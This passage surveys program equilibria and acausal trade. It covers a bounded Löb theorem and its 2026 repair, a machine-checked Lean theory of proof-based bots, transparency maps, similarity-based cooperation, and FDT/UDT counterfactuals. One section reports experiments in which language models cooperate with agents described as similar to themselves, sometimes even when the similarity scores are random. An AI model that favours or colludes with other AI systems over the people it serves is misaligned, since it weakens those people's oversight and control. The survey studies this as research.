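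Let *p*(*k*) be the statement "FairBotₖ shares with a copy of itself" and let *f*(*k*) = *k*. If *p*(*k*) has a proof within the budget, each copy finds it and shares, so S proves □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*). By the theorem, both copies share whenever *k* is large enough.

Critch extends this to programs with different designs and different budgets. A program is *G-fair* if it shares whenever a proof of at most *k* + *G*(ℓ) symbols shows that the other program shares, where ℓ is the other program's length. The *G*(ℓ) term is included because proofs about longer programs are longer. If *G* grows fast enough, programs of any two *G*-fair designs share with each other once both budgets pass some threshold. When the written-out check of a proof is at most proportional in length to the proof itself, Critch's condition allows the modest *G*(ℓ) = 7ℓ².

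### The 2026 repair

The 2016 statement of the bounded theorem has a gap. According to Lionel Levine in *Math for AI safety*, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found it while checking an open problem, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. Levine now describes the theorem as requiring "internal domination", which most likely means that S itself must be able to prove that *f* grows fast enough. The original required only that *f* does grow fast enough. One step of the original proof replaces a length bound with *f*(*k*) inside a statement that S has to prove, and S cannot make that replacement if it cannot prove how fast *f* grows.

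The 2016 theorem fails without the stronger hypothesis, as the following example shows. Let *f*(*k*) equal *k* if S has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most *k* symbols, and 0 if it has one. Assuming S is consistent, *f*(*k*) is always *k*, so *f* grows fast enough for the 2016 theorem. Let *p*(*k*) be the statement 0 = 1. S can prove that no proof of 0 = 1 has at most *f*(*k*) symbols, because either there is none up to length *k*, or *f*(*k*) is 0 and no proof has length 0. So S proves □_f(k) *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for every *k*, and the 2016 theorem would imply that S proves 0 = 1. The stronger hypothesis rules out this *f*, because S cannot prove that *f* keeps growing without proving its own consistency.

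The repair hardly weakens the cooperation result, because FairBotₖ uses *f*(*k*) = *k*, and any reasonable system can prove how fast that function grows. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a bounded Löb theorem for a fully specified system and used it to confirm that two such programs share.

Nobody has worked out how large the budget must be; the existing proofs establish only that a threshold exists. Levine poses the general question as an open problem: given a *k*-symbol proof of □P → P, how long can the shortest proof of P be? A polynomial bound with explicit constants would show whether it is feasible for two actual programs to cooperate in this way. Levine suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and tabulating the smallest budget at which they cooperate.

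### A machine-checked theory

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues formalized the subject in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their earlier workshop paper, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered nine programs and 45 theorems about how they act against one another. An automated pipeline reproved 40 of these theorems on its own. The later formalization has about 159,000 lines, most written by AI models, and adds no axioms to Lean's standard three.

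Duclaux and colleagues use a proof system S that consists of PA and two new constants, one for each action. An extra axiom makes one constant 0 and the other 1, without specifying which is which. They measure a proof's length by its number of symbols. They also prove what Critch had assumed about checking proofs from within the system. Their bound is a polynomial of degree 16, much weaker than the linear bound Critch expected. It is still sufficient because the argument only has to check proofs that are very short compared with *k*.

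They call FairBotₖ *DupocBot*, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image is *CupodBot*, "cooperate unless proof of defection", which is the generous-looking program that keeps against its own copy. What happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same budget was an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solved it for S by exchanging the two actions:

1. The axioms of S treat the two action constants alike. Swapping the constants throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.
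2. If both programs in a match have their actions swapped, including in the statements they try to prove, their searches succeed or fail exactly as before. Both outputs are therefore swapped too.
3. Swapping the actions turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. The match is the same one with the seats exchanged, so the two programs must play opposite actions.
4. DupocBot never shares with a program that keeps. The only possibility left is that DupocBot keeps and CupodBot shares.

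In share-or-keep, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 2. The result holds for every budget, and the argument never mentions the payoffs.

The formalization also corrected a published claim about a program that keeps if it can prove "if I share, the other keeps". With a large enough budget, this program keeps against every opponent, although an earlier paper claimed that it shares with a program that always shares. If the program finds a proof of the conditional, it keeps, so "I share" is false and the conditional is true. By Löb's theorem, the program therefore finds the proof whatever the opponent does. Such self-fulfilling proofs, known as spurious proofs, are a general danger for agents that reason about acts they do not take.

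Duclaux and colleagues then let players choose among eight programs, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 in place of 5, 4, 3 and 2. Mutual keeping is still an equilibrium, but there are also equilibria in which both players always share. In all of these, each player chooses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them. In simulations where programs with higher payoffs became more common, every population ended up fully cooperative. These results depend on which programs are available. With ten programs, 97.5% of the populations ended up fully cooperative.

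### When a search fails

Some matches remain undecided even in this precise setting, because a program may need to prove that another program's search has failed, and that proof can be longer than the budget allows. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it will keep, and share if it finds one. It cannot find one, because it would then share, and the proved statement would be false. So it keeps, but no proof of *k* symbols or fewer shows that it does.

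DupocBot meets this obstacle against a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot, and keeps only if it finds one. Against DupocBot the search fails, so the program shares. DupocBot shares too if it can prove within *k* symbols that this *k*-symbol search fails. Otherwise it keeps, and gets 5 while the other program gets 2.

Whether DupocBot finds its proof is linked to the *bounded consistency problem*. Let Con(*n*) be the statement that no proof in S of at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent S from proving Con(*n*) for each particular *n*, since S can check the finitely many cases, but the length of the shortest proof matters. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that this length is at least *n* to some fixed positive power. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DupocBot finds its proof, then S can prove consistency up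 to nearly *k* symbols in only slightly more than *k* symbols. A proof of Con(*n*) with 2*n* symbols would be too long. In November 2026 they wrote that, to their knowledge, whether such short proofs exist was an open question.

This problem affects PrudentBot most. Duclaux and colleagues built a version that uses the budget *k* for both searches. It keeps against DupocBot, and even against its own copy, unless sufficiently short proofs of failure exist, in which case it shares with both. Barasz and colleagues could use the stronger theory PA+1 for the condition about DefectBot, but a bounded program can only be given a larger budget. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to carry over to bounded programs "with the right parameters", which for PrudentBot probably means a far larger budget for the condition about DefectBot than for the other condition.

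### Proof without contact

Critch imagines two FairBots running on separate computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment, so neither answer can affect the other. According to CDT, each program would have done better to print "keep", since the other would still have printed "share". Critch replies that this better outcome cannot occur. If PA proves only truths, no program can keep while FairBot shares with it. The two answers are linked mathematically because each program derives its answer from the other's code.

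This is closer to acausal trade than anything in a repeated game, but the programs have had some contact. Each received the other's exact code before running, and Critch points out that this exchange, which comes before the decision, is the causal route by which a program benefits from being cooperative. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial part of their setup. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their theorems mean that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single round.

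Disconnected agents cannot exchange code. An agent that knows its own code and is certain that its partner is an exact copy would already know the partner's code. Other agents might not need the full code, because the FairBot derivation uses only the fact that the partner shares if it finds a proof. But a disconnected agent would have to assume that fact, and its guarantee against exploitation would then depend on the assumption being true. If the partner is a program that always keeps, the agent can use the false assumption to prove that the partner shares, share in return, and end up with 2.

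## Partial transparency: agents that cannot read each other's code

A disconnected agent receives no code from its partner, but it may still hold a belief about what the partner is like. Duclaux and colleagues extend program games to cover such beliefs by giving each program, as input, a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. We can therefore use the model to study how much agents must know about each other to cooperate.

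### Transparency maps

Let Σ be a finite set of programs that both players may choose from, including one that always shares and one that always keeps. Each player *i* has a *transparency map* τᵢ, which assigns to each program in Σ a probability distribution over Σ. If the players submit *p*₁ and *p*₂, player 1's program receives τ₁(*p*₂) as its belief about its opponent and plays *p*₁(τ₁(*p*₂)). Player 2's program receives τ₂(*p*₁) and plays *p*₂(τ₂(*p*₁)). Equilibrium means the same as in an ordinary program game.

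If τ₁ always gives probability 1 to the program that player 2 submitted, player 1's program receives full information about player 2's program, as in an ordinary program game. If τ₁ gives the same distribution whatever player 2 submits, the map is *constant* and player 1's program receives no information about player 2's. Many other maps give partial information. For example, a map might identify the program that always keeps but leave all the others indistinguishable.

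An agent's belief about its opponent's program can also be wrong. Duclaux and colleagues adapt DupocBot, their bounded version of FairBot, so that it shares if it assigns a total probability of at least α, the *caution* level, to programs that provably share with it. DupocBot never shares with a program that keeps, but the adapted version can, because its actual opponent may be a program it considers unlikely.

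### Undetectable deviations

Player 1 has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program *p* it might submit, every belief μ its program might receive and every action *x*, the set Σ contains a program *p*′ such that

- τ₂(*p*′) = τ₂(*p*), so player 2's program receives the same belief as before;
- *p*′(μ) = *x*.

A player in this position can change what its program does without changing what the other program observes.

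**Theorem (Duclaux and colleagues).** If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure equilibria of the program game are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game.

To see why, suppose that in equilibrium player 1 plays *a*₁ and player 2 plays *a*₂, and let *x* be player 1's best reply to *a*₂. Player 1 could submit a program that plays *x* but that player 2's program cannot distinguish from the original, so player 2's program would still play *a*₂. In equilibrium this change cannot raise player 1's payoff, so *a*₁ must be a best reply to *a*₂. The same argument applies to player 2, which makes the two actions a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, given a pure Nash equilibrium of the base game, each player can submit a program that always plays that player's equilibrium action. Neither program's action depends on the other program, so neither player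 gains by switching.

In share-or-keep, every program produces the same belief under a constant map, so either player can switch to always keeping without being detected. Mutual keeping is therefore the only pure equilibrium outcome.

Cooperation in share-or-keep fails even if only one player has undetectable deviations. By the first half of the proof, that player keeps in every pure equilibrium. The other player would then get 2 by sharing but can guarantee itself at least 3 by always keeping, so it keeps too.

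A map can reveal a good deal and still leave both players with undetectable deviations. Suppose each program learns only which of two civilizations wrote its opponent. This may be informative, because one civilization may be known for cooperative programs. But if either civilization could have written a program that always keeps or one that always shares, a player can switch between the two programs unnoticed, and mutual keeping is again the only pure equilibrium outcome. Testing a program has a similar weakness. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program seen only on certain test inputs can do anything on the remaining inputs.

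The theorem covers only two players, a finite set of programs known to both, and equilibria in which neither player randomizes. If player 2 randomizes over several programs, player 1's program may receive several different beliefs. For each belief, the definition guarantees a disguised program that keeps on that belief, but it does not guarantee a single program that keeps on all of them. Going beyond these limits does not help traders under a constant map, because they are in effect playing the base game, where keeping dominates.

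### Can an agent deduce the other's program?

Defenders of acausal trade reply that an agent can work out its partner's program from theory. The LessWrong wiki entry *acausal trade* suggests that agents might guess each other's source code or know that they have similar mental architectures, much as people know that other people are broadly like them. Each agent would then know that the other will know, with some probability, whether it cooperates or defects. *Acausal normalcy* (Critch 2023) adds that the agents can write arguments or formal proofs about each other instead of running simulations.

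In a program game, this helps only if the deduced belief depends on the partner's actual program. Suppose an agent correctly deduces that its partner is a FairBot. Given the same evidence, it would have deduced this even if its partner had been a program that always keeps. Its transparency map is therefore constant, even though its belief is true. Replacing simulation with proof doesn't change this, because the proof is still about the deduced program.

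A defender could answer that the evidence would have been different. If the laws of nature favored the evolution of agents that keep, anyone who studied those laws would expect a partner to keep. The belief therefore depends on which kind of agent tends to exist, as in the example of the two civilizations, but not on what a particular agent does. In a universe where 90% of agents share, partners still believe that an agent that keeps is 90% likely to share, and it gets whatever benefit that belief brings.

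Suppose an agent knew the starting conditions of its partner's universe and could compute everything that followed. It would deduce a different program whenever the partner really had a different one. Whether this counts as transparency depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine the partner's program changing. If the program changes but the starting conditions do not, the prediction stays the same and the map is still constant. People who think an agent chooses its algorithm's output wherever that algorithm is predicted would let the prediction change too. Without a view like this, deduction does not produce a cooperative equilibrium in share-or-keep.

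### Cooperation from a similarity signal

Any information the agents do get about each other's actual programs can be very crude. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study programs that observe a single number measuring how different the two programs are. They imagine that a trusted mediator supplies this number, or that the agents can see that the same code base produced them both.

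In their simplest example, each player *i* chooses a threshold θᵢ, and its program shares if the difference it observes is at most θᵢ. The observed difference is

|θ₁ − θ₂| + *Z*ᵢ,

where *Z*ᵢ is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player with all values equally likely. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the observed difference never exceeds it, so both always share and get 4. The table shows what happens in share-or-keep if player 2 stays at 1 and player 1 chooses something else.

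| Player 1's threshold | Chance that player 1 shares | Chance that player 2 shares | Player 1's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100% | 80% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 80% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 20% | 3.4 |

No choice earns more than 4, so two thresholds of 1 form an equilibrium. If player 1 lowers its threshold by a small amount δ, it also raises the observed difference, so its probability of sharing falls by 2δ, while player 2's falls by only δ. Player 1 therefore saves 2δ by sharing less and loses 2δ because player 2 shares less. Player 2's change is exactly half of player 1's, which is the borderline case of the earlier condition *q* − *r* > 1/2. If sharing gave the other player 3 units instead of 2, any move away from 1 would reduce a player's payoff.

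It is also an equilibrium for both players to always keep, or for both to use the same threshold between 0 and 1. At a common threshold of 0.4, each player shares 40% of the time and gets 3.4. Players who aim at different equilibria get a low combined payoff. If one chooses 1 and the other 0.4, the first shares 40% of the time and the second never does, so they get 2.6 and 3.8.

The shape of the noise distribution matters more than its size. If the noise is ten times larger, thresholds ten times higher produce the same results. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no equilibrium in this example is fully cooperative if the noise has no upper limit. With normally distributed noise, the players in share-or-keep can have any common threshold up to the peak of the distribution. They then share at most half the time and get at most 3.5 each.

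Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. Any outcome that gives every player at least its minimax payoff is an equilibrium under some similarity signal, even if the signal can only be 0 or 1. This includes lopsided bargains in which one player always shares and the other shares two thirds of the time. However, the signal that supports such a bargain has to classify two different programs as similar and two exact copies as different.

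More natural signals can lead to equal terms. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the signal treats both players alike, that no pair of programs looks more similar than two copies, and that a program can look as different as possible from its opponent whatever it plays. In symmetric games whose payoffs add up, such as share-or-keep, the two players then receive the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both. Roughly, a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program. This partly settles the terms of a trade, which reading the full code did not do. The result depends on payoffs adding up. Unequal equilibria return when cooperating players must also decide which of them gives way in a further dispute.

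Selfish learning rarely reaches these equilibria unaided. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, letting each network in turn adapt to the other. Without pretraining, the pairs generally ended in mutual defection. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against both its own copy and random opponents, the pair settled into partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs. The average payoff was −2.77, on a scale where mutual defection gives −5 and mutual cooperation −1.

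Causally disconnected agents have no mediator to compare their programs. Each could estimate from theory how similar the two agents are, but this estimate would not change if the other agent lowered its threshold. The estimate would therefore be a constant signal, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a constant signal supports only the Nash equilibria of the base game.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

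Duclaux and colleagues measured how cooperation changes as programs learn more about each other. They used the eight programs and the payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 from their earlier simulations, and adapted every program to act on a belief, as they had done with DupocBot. An adapted program shares if it assigns a probability of at least α to facing an opponent that the original program would share with.

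The transparency level *t* is the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that an observation removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, so an observation that provides 1.5 bits on average gives *t* = 0.5. The tests used two kinds of transparency map. A program considers candidate opponents more likely if they act like its real opponent under a *behavioral* map, or if their code has a similar structure under a *syntactic* map. For each kind, *t* rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

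Full cooperation appeared abruptly. At a caution level of 0.8 with behavioral maps, every equilibrium at *t* = 0.47 was mutual defection. At *t* = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency:

| Caution level α | Lowest *t* with full cooperation, behavioral maps | Lowest *t* with full cooperation, syntactic maps |
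|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no population settled there once full cooperation was available. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges under behavioral maps. For example, populations cycled endlessly among four programs when the caution level was 0.9 and *t* was between 0.34 and 0.37. In these three ranges, mutual cooperation occurred about a fifth of the time.

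These thresholds may not carry over to other games. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up one unit and the other player gains three, so cooperation is easier to sustain than in share-or-keep, where the other player gains two. The results also assume that programs cannot find short proofs that another program's search has failed. Whether they can is the open question about proof length from the previous section. If such proofs exist, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold, because cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, separated from the upper range by gaps.

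### Language models given similarity scores

Experiments on language models can test how existing agents use information about similarity. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of share-or-keep, each reduced by 2. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was a given percentage similar to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers at each level.

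When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When they were given a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%, and GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

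Kundu and colleagues compared these results with an equilibrium model in which the other agent copies any change in strategy with a probability equal to the similarity score. The model predicts cooperation when the score is above 50%, which is again the condition *q* − *r* > 1/2. The language models' written reasoning often fits this account. Arguments resembling Hofstadter's superrationality became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers.

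However, many of the models relied on the score even when it was meaningless. In a further experiment, the researchers told five of them that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated the scores as noise, and even so, when the score was 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. A random score contains no information about the other agent's program, so it cannot support cooperation in equilibrium.

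The models could also overestimate how similar they were. They often gave different answers to a set of very difficult exam questions, and when the researchers based the similarity score on those answers, the models defected almost every time. When the models judged similarity themselves by reading each other's answers and explanations, they gave much higher scores and cooperated far more. Disconnected agents would have to judge their similarity without even seeing each other's answers.

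## Functional and updateless decision theory: what would follow from a different choice

In a program game, an agent that deduces its partner's program from theory gains nothing, because it would have deduced the same thing whatever program the partner actually had. Defenders of acausal trade usually reply that this argument holds the wrong thing fixed. On their view, an agent determines the output of its decision algorithm, and therefore the result wherever anything runs or predicts that algorithm. Two theories express this idea as a formula.

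### What the two theories maximize

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed what became updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai treats the universe as a program that contains the agent's own program S, possibly in several places. S receives an input *X*, made up of the agent's memories and observations, and must return an output *Y*. Every part of the universe that runs S on *X* then gets *Y*, and so does every part that runs a differently written but equivalent program. The agent should return the *Y* with the highest value of

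Σ *M*(*Y*, *E*) *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over possible histories *E* of the universe. *U*(*E*) is the value the agent places on a history, and *M*(*Y*, *E*) is the probability of that history on the supposition that S returns *Y*.

A later version, set out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), ranks whole policies. A policy *f* assigns an output to every possible input, and its value is

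*EU*(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*).

The agent finds the best policy and then takes the action that policy prescribes for the input it received. It doesn't update its beliefs on that input before choosing, which is why the theory is called updateless. In one of Dai's examples, an agent with $100 must decide whether to hand it over after a coin lands heads. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have received $10,000, provided a predictor expected it to pay on heads. With an accurate predictor, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $5,050 on average, compared with $100 for refusing. The agent therefore pays even after seeing heads.

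Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, start from causal decision theory and make two changes. Their agent has beliefs *P*, an observation *x*, and a graph *G* showing which facts depend on which. It chooses the act *a* that maximizes

𝔼(*V* | do(*D* = *a*)).

Here *V* is the value of the outcome, and *D* is a variable for the output of functional decision theory (FDT) on the inputs *P*, *G* and *x*. The "do" operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable and recalculates only what depends on it. CDT applies the operator to the agent's physical act, whereas FDT applies it to *D*, a mathematical fact. A CDT agent also updates its beliefs on the observation *x*, whereas an FDT agent uses *x* to pick out which output to set.

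Suppose two exact copies with the same inputs play share-or-keep. CDT varies one copy's act and holds the other's fixed, so keeping is better by 1. Under FDT both acts depend on *D*. Setting *D* to "share" gives 4 and setting it to "keep" gives 3, so both copies share. UDT compares the same two numbers, because S appears twice in the universe and returns the same output each time.

The copies don't need a common origin. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to two calculators on opposite sides of the universe that both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. They call this link *subjunctive dependence* and distinguish it from mere correlation. In a standard example, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. EDT advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion. FDT allows it because the lesion does not compute or predict the smoker's decision.

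### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

A deterministic algorithm has only one output for a given input. If it outputs "share", then "it outputs 'keep'" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 7337". Yet both formulas depend on what would follow if the algorithm did output "keep". A supposition of this kind is a *logical counterfactual*, or *counterpossible*.

Neither theory explains how to work out what would follow from a different choice. Dai assigned the job to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" without specifying how it would work. Yudkowsky and Soares considered an operator that would revise an agent's beliefs to fit any logical sentence, but found it unclear how to define one. They therefore assume that the agent already has a correct graph *G*, and in 2017 they described working out such graphs from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. The graph already contains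 the link between exact copies, so the result for them assumes that link rather than deriving it.

They regard the gap as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although its falsehood may be a contradiction. But they may find this easy because they don't know whether the conjecture is true. An agent that has finished calculating its own output knows what it is, so to consider a different choice it must suppose something it knows to be false.

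Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that when mathematicians suppose a falsehood in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended an act that it does not in fact recommend, a box would contain both a million dollars and a round square. The agent's revised beliefs would also not be ordinary probabilities, because the agent would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that basic arithmetic refutes.

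Schwarz also asks whether an agent that supposes FDT gives a different output in one problem should hold fixed what FDT does in others. If it doesn't, it might share in one game because of the benefits of sharing in another.

### The five-and-ten problem

Formal proof seems to offer a way to define these suppositions. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that knows its own code and the code of the universe. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome *u* and act *a*, it checks whether Peano arithmetic proves "if I do *a*, the outcome is *u*", and it performs the first act for which there is such a proof.

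When two copies play share-or-keep, it follows from the universe's code that sharing gives 4 and keeping gives 3. If the agent could also prove that some act gives 5, it could combine this with the act's true value to prove that it does not perform that act. But it performs the first act for which it finds such a proof, so arithmetic would be inconsistent. If arithmetic is consistent, the agent finds no proof for 5, moves on to 4 and shares. It doesn't need to be told where its copy is, because the proof has to establish that.

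This agent must know when no proof exists, which no real program can determine in general. An agent that simply acts on a proof it is given can choose badly. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes a case in which one act pays $5 and any other pays $10. A separate program searches for proofs and passes them to the agent. The agent does an act if it receives a valid proof that the act pays *u* and that not doing it pays at most *u*.

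Write *A* for the agent's act and *U* for its payment. Let X be the statement

(*A* = five → *U* = 5) and (*A* ≠ five → *U* ≤ 5),

and suppose the search program looks for a proof of X.

| | Line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If X is provable, the agent receives a proof of X | how the search program works |
| 2 | If X is provable, *A* = five | the agent acts on valid proofs |
| 3 | If X is provable, the first half of X is true | taking five pays 5 |
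| 4 | If X is provable, the second half of X is true | "*A* ≠ five" is false, so it implies anything |
| 5 | □X → X | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | X | Löb's theorem |

The proof therefore exists, and the agent takes $5 instead of $10. The statement it proved, "If I don't take the five, I get at most 5", is true as a material conditional, but only because the agent takes the five.

The same problem can prevent trade between exact copies. In this case, X is the statement "if I keep, I get 3, and if I don't keep, I get at most 3". If both copies receive proofs from a program that searches for a proof of X, both keep.

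*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that such an agent has been hard-coded to look for one arbitrary statement. Slepnev did design his search program to produce this failure, but the failure could also happen by accident. Suppose the universe runs a long calculation before paying the $10. A non-spurious proof that $10 is available must work through that calculation, which can make it longer than the spurious proof. A search that favors short proofs may then find the spurious one first.

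### Repairs and their costs

The best-known repair is the *chicken rule*, in which the agent does whatever it can prove it will not do. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, credits the basic idea jointly to Vladimir Nesov. The agent works in three steps:

1. If the proof system proves that the agent does not perform some act, it performs that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each act it finds a value *u* such that the system proves "if I do this, I get *u*".
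3. It performs the act with the highest value.

For copies in share-or-keep, the system proves that sharing gives 4 and keeping gives 3. If it also proved that sharing gives 0, it would prove that the agent does not share. The agent would then share at once, so the system would have proved something false. A system that proves only true statements therefore proves no spurious values, and both copies share.

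This works because the agent cannot prove in advance what it will do. The agent needs a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops, because it must know that certain proofs do not exist. An earlier version limited the length of proofs instead, but Slepnev objects that the code of the universe does not determine the right limit. The agent also fails if it cannot prove a value for some act.

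*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* discusses another repair, which is to hide the agent's source code from its own proof system. Line 2 of the derivation then fails, because the system cannot derive how the agent responds to a proof. But this restores a barrier between the agent and the rest of the world. It also seems poorly suited to trade, since a system without the agent's code cannot determine that a partner runs the same code.

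Agents that use probabilities can instead occasionally act at random, so that no act has probability zero. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes this as the counterpart of the chicken rule. However, it can undo cooperation between copies. Suppose both normally share, but each independently keeps with a small probability ε. When one keeps, the other still shares with probability 1 − ε, so keeping appears to be worth 5 − 2ε and sharing 4 − 2ε, which reproduces CDT's answer. To avoid this, the copies would have to experiment at the same moments, which disconnected agents cannot arrange unless they already share a source of randomness.

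### Which computations count as the same?

Real partners are unlikely to be exact copies. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. In share-or-keep, sharing is then worth 3.6 and keeping 3.4, so the agent should share. The graph is easy to draw if the opponent's code refers to the agent's algorithm and then sometimes reverses the answer. They had no general method for algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it, as the algorithms of disconnected agents that arose separately normally would.

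MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm, because he concludes that the answer depends on how we interpret their outputs. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours has none and omits it wherever ours has one. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign means the opposite abroad, but different functions if it means the same.

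A defender of FDT can answer that the foreign calculator's display depends on the same sum under either interpretation, so the theory need not choose between them. MacAskill's broader version of the objection is harder to answer, because most accounts of physical computation let one process implement many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm under some mapping, then supposing a different output from the algorithm would also mean supposing a different economy.

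He also argues that FDT draws an arbitrary line between predictions and mere statistical regularities. Suppose two agents' choices match 90% of the time. EDT then recommends sharing, since *q* − *r* is 0.8. FDT also recommends sharing if the match comes from similar reasoning, but recommends keeping if it comes from, say, a shared national habit. If the cases varied gradually from habit to reasoning, FDT would have to change its recommendation at some point. EDT also changes its recommendation when *q* − *r* passes 1/2, but it does so because the correlation has changed, whereas FDT could do so while the correlation stays the same.

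The problem is worse when the agents have different goals. The variable *D* stands for FDT's output on one agent's inputs. A partner with other beliefs or values runs FDT on other inputs, so its output is a different variable. Changing *D* affects the partner only if *G* links the two variables, and the formula does not determine whether *G* should link them. Without a link, the agent keeps, as it does under CDT.

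Yudkowsky and Soares assume such a link in some of their examples. In one, ten FDT agents can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. They vote because each knows that the others will reason the same way. But these voters face identical payoffs, unlike Oesterheld's pair, in which one agent cares about suffering and the other about art. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post called the case of identical algorithms and payoffs trivial and the case of different algorithms moderately difficult. For different payoffs, the commenter wrote, "we have no foothold at all".

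A comment on Dai's post raises a related doubt about a case in which two people each design an AI to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the programs hidden from each other. If the designers would defect themselves, they should apparently program their AIs to defect too, even if this means adding an exception to an updateless algorithm. Similar algorithms are then not enough to ensure cooperation, because either designer may have added that exception.

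Agents that differ from each other may also differ in how well they predict, and the better predictor does not always benefit. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total at most 10, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The person reasons that the agent will predict any choice and adapt to it, so the person writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

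Perhaps agents could create a link by believing in it. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, Armstrong's work on choices involving copies and similar agents, discusses "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how agents' decisions are related that come true if the agents hold them. In share-or-keep, two agents who both believe they will choose alike will both share, and their belief will be correct. If both believe their choices are independent, both will keep, and nothing they see will contradict that belief. Disconnected agents have no way to agree on which belief to hold.

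### Is the advice rational?

Critics also reject the advice these theories give when the link is clear. In MacAskill's example Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100, and Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected you to take Right. FDT recommends Left, because if your algorithm chose Left, she would almost certainly not have put a bomb there. MacAskill thinks this violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the basic principle that an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best one.

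In a reply below the essay, the researcher Abram Demski defends the choice as the best policy by the agent's prior beliefs, which UDT uses to rank policies. By those beliefs, taking Left carries a tiny risk of death, and taking Right costs $100 almost every time. Demski adds that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, so that the other ways things could have gone count too. Another comment points out that the answer depends on what the predictor's simulation of you saw. If it saw no bomb, your response to seeing one did not affect the prediction, and UDT also takes Right.

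The dispute matters for trade, for example when an agent learns for certain that its partner has kept. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, the agent should keep too, because keeping yields 3 and sharing yields 2. An updateless agent might still share if the partner's choice had depended on a prediction of how the agent would respond to such news.

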